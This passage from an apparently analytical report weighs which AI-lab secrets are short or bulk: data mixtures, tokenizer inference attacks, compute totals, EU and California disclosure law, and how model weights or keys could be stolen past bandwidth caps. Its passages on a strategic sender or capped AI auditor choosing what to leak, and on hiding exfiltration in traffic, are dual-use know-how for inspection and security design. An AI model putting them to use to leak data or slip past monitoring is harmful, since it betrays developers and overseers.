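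Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*. They compared nine ways of choosing proportions and found that simple rules based on the number of tokens in each source did better than manual or learned proportions. Their own method, which also uses small trial runs to estimate each source's usefulness, trained models up to 10.6 times as fast as the manual baselines. A version that needs less compute, in which a language model rates samples from each source, did about as well. Bad proportions can therefore waste most of a training budget, but a rival can avoid them with published methods.

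Nvidia's *CLIMB* (2025) grouped web pages by topic and used small models to search for the best proportions over several rounds. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens of the resulting mixture scored 2% higher than Meta's Llama 3.2 model of the same size. The two models trained on different text, so the proportions may not explain the whole difference. A more informative comparison is with random sampling from Nvidia's own data, where choosing the proportions to suit social science questions raised scores by 5%.

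Searching for good proportions can take little compute. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on a billion tokens each, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a mixture will do. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the mixture it predicted would do best, and that model beat 64 others of the same size trained on different mixtures. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the search took about 2% as much compute as training the final model. If the same share held for a $100 million run, a rival could find good proportions for about $2 million instead of stealing them.

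### Whether proportions work with different data

A rival rarely has the same data as the developer whose proportions it has learned, and the best proportions depend on what is in each category. A quarter of Llama 3's training tokens, or 3.9 trillion, are mathematics and reasoning. A rival with only 500 billion such tokens would have to use each one about eight times to copy that share. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text, but further repetition adds less and less. This rival would probably do better with a smaller share of mathematics.

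Companies' data categories may not match either, because Meta's 25% depends on how its classifiers separate reasoning from general knowledge, and another company's classifiers would put the boundary elsewhere. The best proportions also change with the length of the training run, as *AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found, although *RegMix* shows that a search with tiny models can still find a good mixture.

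The best evidence that proportions carry over comes from *Olmix* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Chen, Murray and colleagues changed a model's set of data sources five times, as developers do when they add or revise datasets. Keeping the old proportions among the unaffected sources and recomputing only the rest worked as well as a full new search and took 74% less compute. The final mixture improved results by 11.6% over training without adjusting the proportions. However, the unaffected sources contained exactly the same text as before, an advantage a rival has only for public datasets that both companies use.

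For most rivals, then, the 17 bits are a starting point for a search they could run anyway. The coarsest information probably carries over best. If a company had planned to make mathematics 5% of its tokens, a leak of two or three bits showing that a leading competitor uses 25% would give it good reason to test a higher share, whatever data it owned.

### How a tokenizer reveals proportions

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a mixture without any leak. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Many companies publish the ordered list of merges, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what their queries will cost.

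*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) showed that the order of a tokenizer's merges reveals what kinds of text it was trained on. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in code and rare in prose.

Suppose "th" occurs 30 times per thousand bytes in English prose and 5 times in code, while a semicolon before a line break occurs 20 times in code and never in prose. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been more common in the mixture. If *a* is the share of code, then 20*a* > 30(1 − *a*) + 5*a*, so code made up more than two-thirds of the text. Every merge adds more inequalities, because the merged pair must have been the most common at that step. The researchers counted pairs in their own samples of each category. Because such samples never match the original text exactly, the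 researchers solved for the proportions that violate the inequalities least.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five categories, the typical error was 0.02 percentage points for natural languages, 0.06 for programming languages and 1.3 for kinds of English text, such as books and web pages. Random guesses were off by about 20 points. The method is less precise when the attacker's samples differ from the original data, as they usually will. With ten languages, the typical error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 points when the researchers used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on general web pages. Even so, an estimate that put three of Llama 3's four proportions within two points would leave at most 125 candidates and supply about 10 of the 17 bits.

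Hayase and colleagues estimated that the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code, and that non-English text made up 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 47% for Mistral NeMo's. They estimated 58% code for the tokenizer that Anthropic apparently used for its first two generations of Claude. Anthropic did not publish the tokenizer for Claude 3, which removed this source of information.

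These figures describe the text that trained the tokenizer, and a developer can train the model on different text. Readers can use Meta's published figures to check whether the two match.

| Model and category | Estimate from the tokenizer | Meta's figure for the model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023), web pages | 11% | 82% |
| LLaMA, books | 23% | 4.5% |
| LLaMA, scientific papers | 8% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 (2024), code | 30% | 17% |
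| Llama 3, languages other than English | 48% | 8% |

The gap for Llama 3 arises because Meta reused GPT-3.5's list of 100,000 merges and added 27,744 of its own, mainly to handle more languages, and the estimate covers only the additions. For the first LLaMA, Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text, with far more books. An error of 71 points in the estimate for web pages would be far larger than any error in their tests.

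A rival who inferred LLaMA's training mixture from its tokenizer and copied it would have used about an eighth as much web text as Meta did. A tokenizer is better evidence of what a developer wants its models to handle than of its training mixture. Non-English text rose from 3% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer to 39% for GPT-4o's, which fits OpenAI's announcement that the newer model was more multilingual.

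### Sources and filtering rules

A filtering rule can be as short as a set of proportions but far more useful to a rival. Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face described one in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). They had a language model rate web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept only pages that scored at least 3. This cut 15 trillion tokens of web text to 1.3 trillion. In small models trained on 350 billion tokens, the filter raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

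An engineer could state that filtering rule in about 100 characters. Rivals can also reuse it much more easily than proportions, because every developer can download the same public archive of web pages and apply the rule to it.

The value of a source's name depends on whether a rival can get the data. The name of a public website that rivals have overlooked is worth nearly as much as its text, since they can collect the text themselves. If the source is a private archive under licence, they learn only whom to approach. Each leaked name exposes only one source, so a list loses value gradually unless a few entries are much more valuable than the others.

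Some entries can also cost the owner money in court, even if competitors couldn't use them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The name of such a library takes fewer than 20 bytes. A strategic sender that wanted to hurt a developer might choose to leak that name over any technical secret.

Tokenizers leak information about sources too. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, point to "davidjl", a token in OpenAI's tokenizers that comes from a Reddit user's data. They trained many trial tokenizers with and without a given dataset, then checked whether the target tokenizer's vocabulary contained the unusual tokens that appeared only when the dataset was included. Against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, the attack scored 0.771, which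 means it would rank a dataset the tokenizer had trained on above one it hadn't about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The attack worked better on large datasets and large vocabularies.

A score of 0.771 corresponds to answering a yes-or-no question correctly about 70% of the time, if the attack's scores follow two bell curves of the same width. Each answer carries about 0.12 bits. But an outsider can ask about any number of datasets, and about 1,000 answers would add up to roughly 120 bits if they were independent.

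Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain that rare tokens matter because a rare string gets into the vocabulary only if some dataset repeats it often enough, while a common string becomes a token whatever data the developer uses. Their attack concentrates on rare tokens. It outperforms the earlier attack overall and uses 8 to 20 trial tokenizers instead of 96, but it does not always do better when false alarms must be very rare.

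Their analysis also implies that the order of merges reveals the proportions but adds almost no information about individual datasets. A developer who shuffles the order may therefore obscure the proportions without hiding which datasets were used. Removing rare tokens weakens the attack, but Jain and colleagues could still detect traces of the removal, and Tong and colleagues found that removing them makes the tokenizer less efficient. Both teams measured their success on tokenizers whose training data they knew, so their scores are weaker evidence of what an outsider could learn from a commercial tokenizer.

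### Where the European Union draws the line

EU law limits which of these facts a developer may keep secret. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text scraped. For small companies, the Commission's *General FAQ* gives a limit of the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that publishes no summary.

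The template doesn't ask for "the exact mix and composition of data sources". For each type of content, such as text or images, a provider only picks one of three very broad ranges for the total amount, which reveals at most 1.6 bits. The European Commission also wants to keep secret how providers curate their data. It asks about processing mainly where this affects legal rights, as with copyright and the removal of illegal content. Providers need to say little about licensed data, and they can describe a private dataset in general terms if its use isn't publicly known.

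The facts a developer can keep secret are therefore much shorter than the ones it must publish. A developer that scraped a million domains would have to publish 100,000 domain names, or about 1.5 megabytes, but could withhold 17 bits of proportions and a one-sentence filter. This division makes sense if the purpose is to let copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, since they need names and have little use for percentages. It also fits the evidence that a good filter is valuable to competitors.

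A list of sources can partly reveal the proportions. A rival could download the listed sites, measure how much text each contains and estimate the raw mixture. The rival would still not know how much of that text the developer filtered out, or which parts it used more than once.

### xAI's challenge to California's law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish a summary, but gives less guidance on how detailed it must be. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law.

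In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It says its choice of "the best mixture" of public and private data would be extremely valuable to competitors, and that competitors who learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. In the motion's example, many developers might collect court rulings from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious site such as Justia could gain an advantage. xAI argues that the law forcing disclosure is too vague to follow and violates the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation and compelling it to speak.

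California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the state's lawyers also say that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish.

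In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the company's trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between datasets matter, but had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. But *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his remark that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, though that was not enough to block the law in the meantime.

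The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will stay open whichever side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts still fear a broad ruling could undermine other disclosure requirements for AI companies.

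The company's argument is strongest for cleaning methods and for public sources that rivals have overlooked, because competitors could use either immediately. It is weaker for dataset sizes, because even exact counts would not reveal the training mixture. A developer can repeat a small dataset many times and use only part of a large one. The law also allows estimates and ranges for datasets that keep changing.

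The damage AB 2013 could do depends largely on how much detail the state can demand, a limit that one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer to define. OpenAI's summary names only broad groups that any competitor would have guessed, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. If California accepts summaries like that, the law exposes almost nothing a rival could use, but requiring a full list of sources and a description of each filter would expose the most valuable part of the middle layer.

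### Short and bulk secrets in training data

Llama 3's four data proportions can be stated in fewer than 20 bits, so an AI auditor capped at 80 bits a session could pass them all on in one session. Proportions are also hard to hide from anyone allowed to sample the data. Suppose a verifier draws 1,000 equal-sized passages at random from the training stream to check them against the prover's declaration, and records only which of four categories each belongs to. It collects at most 2,000 bits and learns every proportion to within about three percentage points. To protect its mixture, a prover would need the sealed computer to do the sampling and report only whether the passages matched.

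Filtering rules are also short secrets, and they should have stricter protection than the proportions because rivals can apply them to their own data. A full list of sources is usually too long to count as a short secret, but its most damaging entries are only a few bytes each, so someone choosing what to leak could send just those.

The data itself is a bulk secret. At 80 bits a session, copying 60 terabytes would take about six trillion sessions. Smaller collections can be worth more per byte. DeepSeek, for example, used 26,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers to train R1. At 200 bytes each, they come to about 5 megabytes, which would still take some 500,000 sessions to copy. An 80-bit limit therefore protects even a small dataset from copying, but someone could still report in a single session that the dataset exists and where its owner found it.

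## Compute totals: what one number reveals

A model's training compute is a single number, and outsiders often know it roughly before anything leaks. For an open model, they can calculate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by the usual six operations per parameter per token. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's published figure.

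To estimate the total compute used to train a closed model, outsiders have to guess how many chips the developer used, for how long, and at what share of full speed they ran. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 50,000 of them running at 40% of full speed for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If each of the three guesses could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the highest possible total would be roughly ten times the lowest.

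### The bits in a compute total

Suppose a leak narrows that tenfold range to an interval whose top is 25% above its bottom. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, slightly more than ten such intervals fit into the range. If they are all equally likely, the leak carries

log2(ln 10 / ln 1.25) = log2(2.303 / 0.223) = log2(10.3) ≈ 3.4 bits.

An estimate that could be 25% out in either direction is less precise and carries about 2.4 bits.

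These bits become useful to a rival who also knows how good the model is. Suppose two models get the same scores on public tests, but the first took 8 × 10^25 operations and the second took 2 × 10^25. The second model's maker is then four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that methods improve sixfold a year, which would make this a lead of about nine months. But if outsiders know each total only to within a factor of two either way, the ratio could be anything from 1 to 16, and they can't tell whether there is a lead.

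Even exact totals don't show how the company gained its lead. It might have a better architecture, cleaner data or a better learning-rate formula. A rival that considers 16 explanations equally likely still needs four more bits of information to identify the right one. The lead may also be partly an illusion, because the total for one training run omits the compute used for earlier experiments and for any larger model that generated some of the training data, both of which could be large.

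### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gives the pretraining loss for each of the company's main models. This is the loss before reinforcement learning and other later training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

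The record covers the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Rivals can use these rates to estimate how far ahead OpenAI's unreleased work is. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an internal model from November has a loss of 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The difference of 0.029 is about ten weeks of progress at the new rate, or 16 months at the old one.

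As the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the record also shows that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, as one would expect if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model. OpenAI left this out of its announcement of o1 in September 2024, when it would have been a useful hint that a laboratory could add reasoning to a model it already had.

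Other readers combined the record with public remarks to work out when OpenAI trained its models. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw matches the bend in METR's graph to a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the product of two years of research. gw then estimates a gap of five to six months between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2, long enough for a large training run of three or four months. gw offers this only as a working explanation until someone finds a better one.

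All these inferences depend on figures that may be less reliable than they look. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

A model's loss reveals more to a rival who also knows how much compute was used to train it. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, as in OpenAI's 2020 study, that improvement would take about 30 times as much compute with unchanged methods. A rival who learned that the newer model used only five times as much could attribute the remaining factor of six to better methods and data. This estimate would be rough because the exponent comes from older models and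 different text, but the rival couldn't make it from either number alone.

### Anthropic's bound of 10^26 operations

Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two companies' figures are on different scales, so they show how fast each is improving but not which has the better pretrained model. Anthropic's figures also show how far its products trail its internal work. Fable 5.2, its best public model, has a loss of 0.237, while an internal model from November has 0.225.

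Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates were typically too high. A colleague clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

This was at most one bit of information to someone who had considered totals above and below 10^26 equally likely for a given model, but it still changed several other estimates. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind AI models, had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another LessWrong thread, Nesov looked for new guesses that would fit both the bound and Anthropic's prices.

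| Nesov's guess about the Opus 4 models | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format used in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Parameters active for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute implied by the two rows above | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Chips needed, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Many other combinations would fit the bound just as well, so the right-hand column is a guess about Anthropic's models. Because Kaplan said "most," it is also unclear which models the bound covers. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more compute.

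The disclosure matters to inspectors as well as competitors. The thread's author, backslashN, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because it suggests that a developer could train a frontier model on a smaller, less visible cluster. At 40% of full speed, 25,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. A developer violating an agreement would also need those methods, which Kaplan did not disclose. But the bound, like the announcement of o1, shows others what is possible, in this case training a frontier model with less compute than many of them had assumed.

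### Why a company might want the number known

Both companies had reasons to publish anyway. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits need a shared measure, so one company had to publish first. Kaplan says Anthropic published its own curve in response.

The bound on compute also supports Anthropic's position on regulation. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 the company has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Its case is stronger if leading models already fall below the current threshold. Anthropic may also have a commercial motive, since a company that reaches the frontier with little compute looks efficient to investors and recruits.

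Anthropic has been much more protective of other information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove, it said, confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic evidently considers a bound on compute less damaging to disclose than the redacted evidence, but it chose the bound, its wording and its timing. An inspection might demand a more exact figure at a worse time.

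### Compute thresholds in law

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose is 10^23 operations, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Above 10^25, the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the extra duties for such models, which include notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

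California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. If a provider notified the European Commission about a model but treated it as below California's threshold, anyone who knew both facts could infer that its compute was between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

Notification can also reveal a developer's plans. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training finishes. The Commission would then know that a large run was under way, even without an exact total.

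EU law limits who receives more detailed facts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks each item as intended for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. Downstream providers receive their items without asking, but the authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose. The form accepts a range instead of an exact value for some items.

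The AI Act's annexes include training compute in the information meant for the authorities, but not in the information meant for downstream providers. This division is sensible because a downstream provider may also be a competitor, and it can build a product without knowing how much compute went into the model.

### What rounding and threshold answers hide

The table shows how much different answers would reveal about a model that took 4.2 × 10^25 operations if outsiders initially knew only that the total was between 10^24 and 10^27, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

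| Answer | Range that remains | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| "4.2 × 10^25" | 4.15 to 4.25 × 10^25 | 8.2 |
| An interval 25% wide | For example, 3.8 to 4.75 × 10^25 | 5.0 |
| "Between 10^25 and 10^26" | Tenfold | 1.6 |
| "Not above 10^26" | A hundredfold | 0.6 |

The tenfold range leaves out most of what a competitor would want to know. Two models that perform alike could both fall in it even if one had used nearly ten times as much compute as the other, so the range would show almost nothing about their makers' relative efficiency. Disclosing only whether a run crossed a threshold reveals even less, and hardly anything when everybody already expects the answer. If outsiders were 99% sure that a run would stay below the limit, confirmation would give them about 0.01 bits of information.

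This protection disappears if the verifier can keep choosing new thresholds. Each answer can halve the remaining range on the logarithmic scale, so four answers can narrow a tenfold range to an interval about 15% wide. The parties therefore need to fix the thresholds before the inspection starts.

Companies can also report shares instead of totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among different uses, to give the public and governments a better view of AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures like this to verify a slowdown. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. A rival who can estimate the company's total compute can use these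 shares to calculate how much goes to each use. If the rival estimates from chip purchases that the company has the equivalent of a million H100s, a share of 66% implies that about 660,000 of them are used for research on new capabilities.

### What repeated reports reveal

A compute total that is harmless when reported once may do some harm when reported every week. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute. He argues that a series of aggregate reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip availability and outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An adversary could combine this information with satellite images and data on power consumption,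 hiring and publications, and could store the reports to analyse later with better AI.

Suppose a developer's weekly totals over six weeks are 1, 1, 6, 6, 6 and 1, in units of 10^24 operations. Their sum, 2.1 × 10^25, reveals only the average level of activity. The weekly figures suggest that a major run started in the third week and lasted three weeks, and they show that the developer can increase its computing sixfold from one week to the next. A competitor could use the dates to predict a release. A foreign government may care more about the sixfold increase, because it indicates how quickly the developer's country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. A year of weekly totals at 3.4 bits each comes to 177 bits, or fewer if some weeks can be predicted from others.

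A yes-or-no answer about whether a run has passed a compute threshold can leak the same kind of information if it arrives promptly. If a monitor reports that a run passed 10^25 operations 20 days after it began, the run has averaged 5 × 10^23 a day. That takes about 14,500 H100s running at 40% of full speed, so the monitor has disclosed the size of the cluster through the date of its answer.

Daley has no measured case of such a leak from an inspection, but outsiders have tried similar inferences with much less data. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a graph of unnamed models with their dates and capability scores. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user noticed that two of the unnamed models shared dates with public models and took them to be other versions of the same pretrained models. The user also guessed that another was a Mythos model because of its timing and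 high score. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can easily check these guesses, but the user needed only one graph to make them, and an intelligence service would have far better sources.

Delaying the reports or combining them into an annual total would hide most of this. But the agreement Daley describes is meant to give warning, and a report that arrives after a developer has trained and copied a forbidden model is too late. A prover that fears espionage will want to send less, which leaves the verifier less certain and more inclined to demand further access. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also lets the verifier infer more from the same reports, so Daley expects that better monitoring will sometimes make agreement harder.

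Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, which means that the parties can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and that the prover can check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. For compute totals, the parties would have to test what a whole series of reports reveals when combined with public data, because testing each report alone would miss the three-week run. Daley considers it unproven that any system could achieve this against a state, and no rule about the reports can control what the state learns from its own satellites and spies.

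## Model weights: a bulk secret and its short exceptions

A leak of a model's compute total may reveal only 3 or 4 bits, but the model's weights are one of the largest files a developer owns. A trillion weights take up one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) at 8 bits each, or two terabytes at 16 bits each. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, puts the weight files of today's leading models at several terabytes.

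### What a fragment is worth

Each layer of a language model calculates with the numbers that the previous layer produced. Most of those numbers are sums of thousands of products, with one weight in each product. Suppose a thief has a random 1% of the weights and sets the rest to zero. If the products are independent and average zero, each sum has a correlation of only 0.1 (the square root of 1%) with the correct one, and the next layer starts from those wrong numbers.

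Even a thief with a random 90% of the weights would have trouble. The correlation with the full model's output would be 0.95 after one layer, but in a plain chain of 80 layers it would fall to about 0.015. Real models hold up better because they also pass each layer's input forward unchanged, and further training could probably repair much of the damage. With only 1% of the weights, further training would have almost nothing to work with. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes, without testing it, that part of a model is far less valuable to a thief than the whole. This assumption fits the way the models calculate.

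A complete layer is more informative than scattered weights, though it can't generate text by itself. In a model with a trillion weights and 80 layers, one layer takes up about 12.5 gigabytes. Its shape reveals the model's width and, if the model is a mixture of experts, the number of experts. Outsiders have also measured width through public interfaces. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

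The architecture, however, is a short secret that can be stolen without taking 12.5 gigabytes. Files in safetensors, a common format for open models, begin with an index that gives the name, shape and number format of every block of weights. A strategic sender with access to such a file would send a summary of the index instead of the weights.

The weights themselves show threshold loss, and the threshold is most of what it takes to run the model.

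### Caps on outgoing data

A file's large size protects it only if someone limits how fast data can leave. A connection that carries a billion bits a second can send a terabyte in a little over two hours. Toner mentions that in spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US developers.

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a remedy, which Brown and colleagues summarise as limiting uploads from a model's servers to the minimum that customers need. The proposal relies on the model's size. Emails and source code are small enough to leave unnoticed among ordinary traffic, but a thief stealing the weights has to move a file that may be as large as everything the model writes for its customers in a day.

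Suppose a company has a one-terabyte model and sends its customers a terabyte of text a day. If it caps outgoing data at that level, a thief who fully controls the servers needs a whole day to get the weights out, and no customer receives an answer that day. A thief who hides in 1% of the traffic needs 100 days, which gives the company more time to notice. If the company also compresses its text tenfold before sending it, it can lower the cap tenfold, and the 100 days become 1,000. But Brown and colleagues reported in January 2026 that lossy compression can shrink the data a thief needs to take by a factor of 16 to 100, which would cut the 1,000 days to between ten days and two months.

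Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company restricted outbound traffic to keep anyone from stealing the full weights. Anthropic's report on the release lists bandwidth controls among the measures that protect the weights against non-state attackers. In the announcement, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said it expected to reach the point where stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had "otherwise significantly compromised" its systems, so the limits were not yet that tight in May 2025.

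Such a cap does not protect short secrets. A one-kilobyte training recipe is a billionth of a terabyte of daily traffic, so any limit high enough to serve customers would let the recipe out. A cap also does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, or an intruder from using the model on the company's own servers.

### The key to an encrypted copy

Developers can encrypt the weights they store, typically with a 256-bit key. The key is about 31 billion times shorter than a one-terabyte file, but it is as valuable as the file to anyone who already has the encrypted copy (the ciphertext), and useless to anyone else.

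The danger of a leaked key therefore depends on where the ciphertext is. A thief who learns an employee's password still has to move a terabyte past the cap, but one who learns the key may not have to move anything. The ciphertext may already be outside, perhaps in a backup at another company or on a disk that someone copied years earlier in the hope that the key would leak. Changing the key doesn't protect a copy that has already left, because the old key still opens it.

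An inspection could create this situation. Suppose the verifier keeps an encrypted copy of the declared model so that the prover can't later swap in a different one. The verifier then lacks only the 256-bit key. If it can try 2^80 keys, it needs to learn only 176 bits of the key, and a few small leaks could add up to that.

A hash of the file would be a safer way to hold the prover to its declaration, because nobody can turn a hash back into weights. If the inspection requires the ciphertext, the prover can split the key into two random-looking numbers and store them on separate devices. Recovering the key takes both numbers, and a leak of either one alone reveals nothing about it.

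### Small differences from a public model

Many models are improved versions of another model, and anyone who has the original needs only the difference to reconstruct the new one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a training method that keeps this difference small. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each block the product of two thin blocks of new numbers. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest setting, LoRA multiplies a column of 4,096 numbers by a row of 4,096, so 8,192 numbers describe the whole change to the block.

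*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. When the company trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on both. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on a larger and harder set, LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning learned in almost the same way and did about equally well on AIME problems outside the training set. The rank-1 change to Llama consists of 3 million numbers, which take up 6 megabytes at 16 bits each, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

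Thinking Machines had expected this result, because reinforcement learning of this kind supplies very little information. If the only reward is whether the final answer is right, each attempt supplies at most one bit. The Llama run on the harder set, with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's 671 billion weights on 5.3 million attempts, which by the same count supplied at most about 670 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but did not test this.

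*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) made the difference much smaller still. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes a set of possible changes in advance and trains only how much of each to add. All the layers can share the same few amounts. Thirteen amounts of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Anyone with the original model and the fixed set of changes could rebuild the improved model from those 26 bytes.

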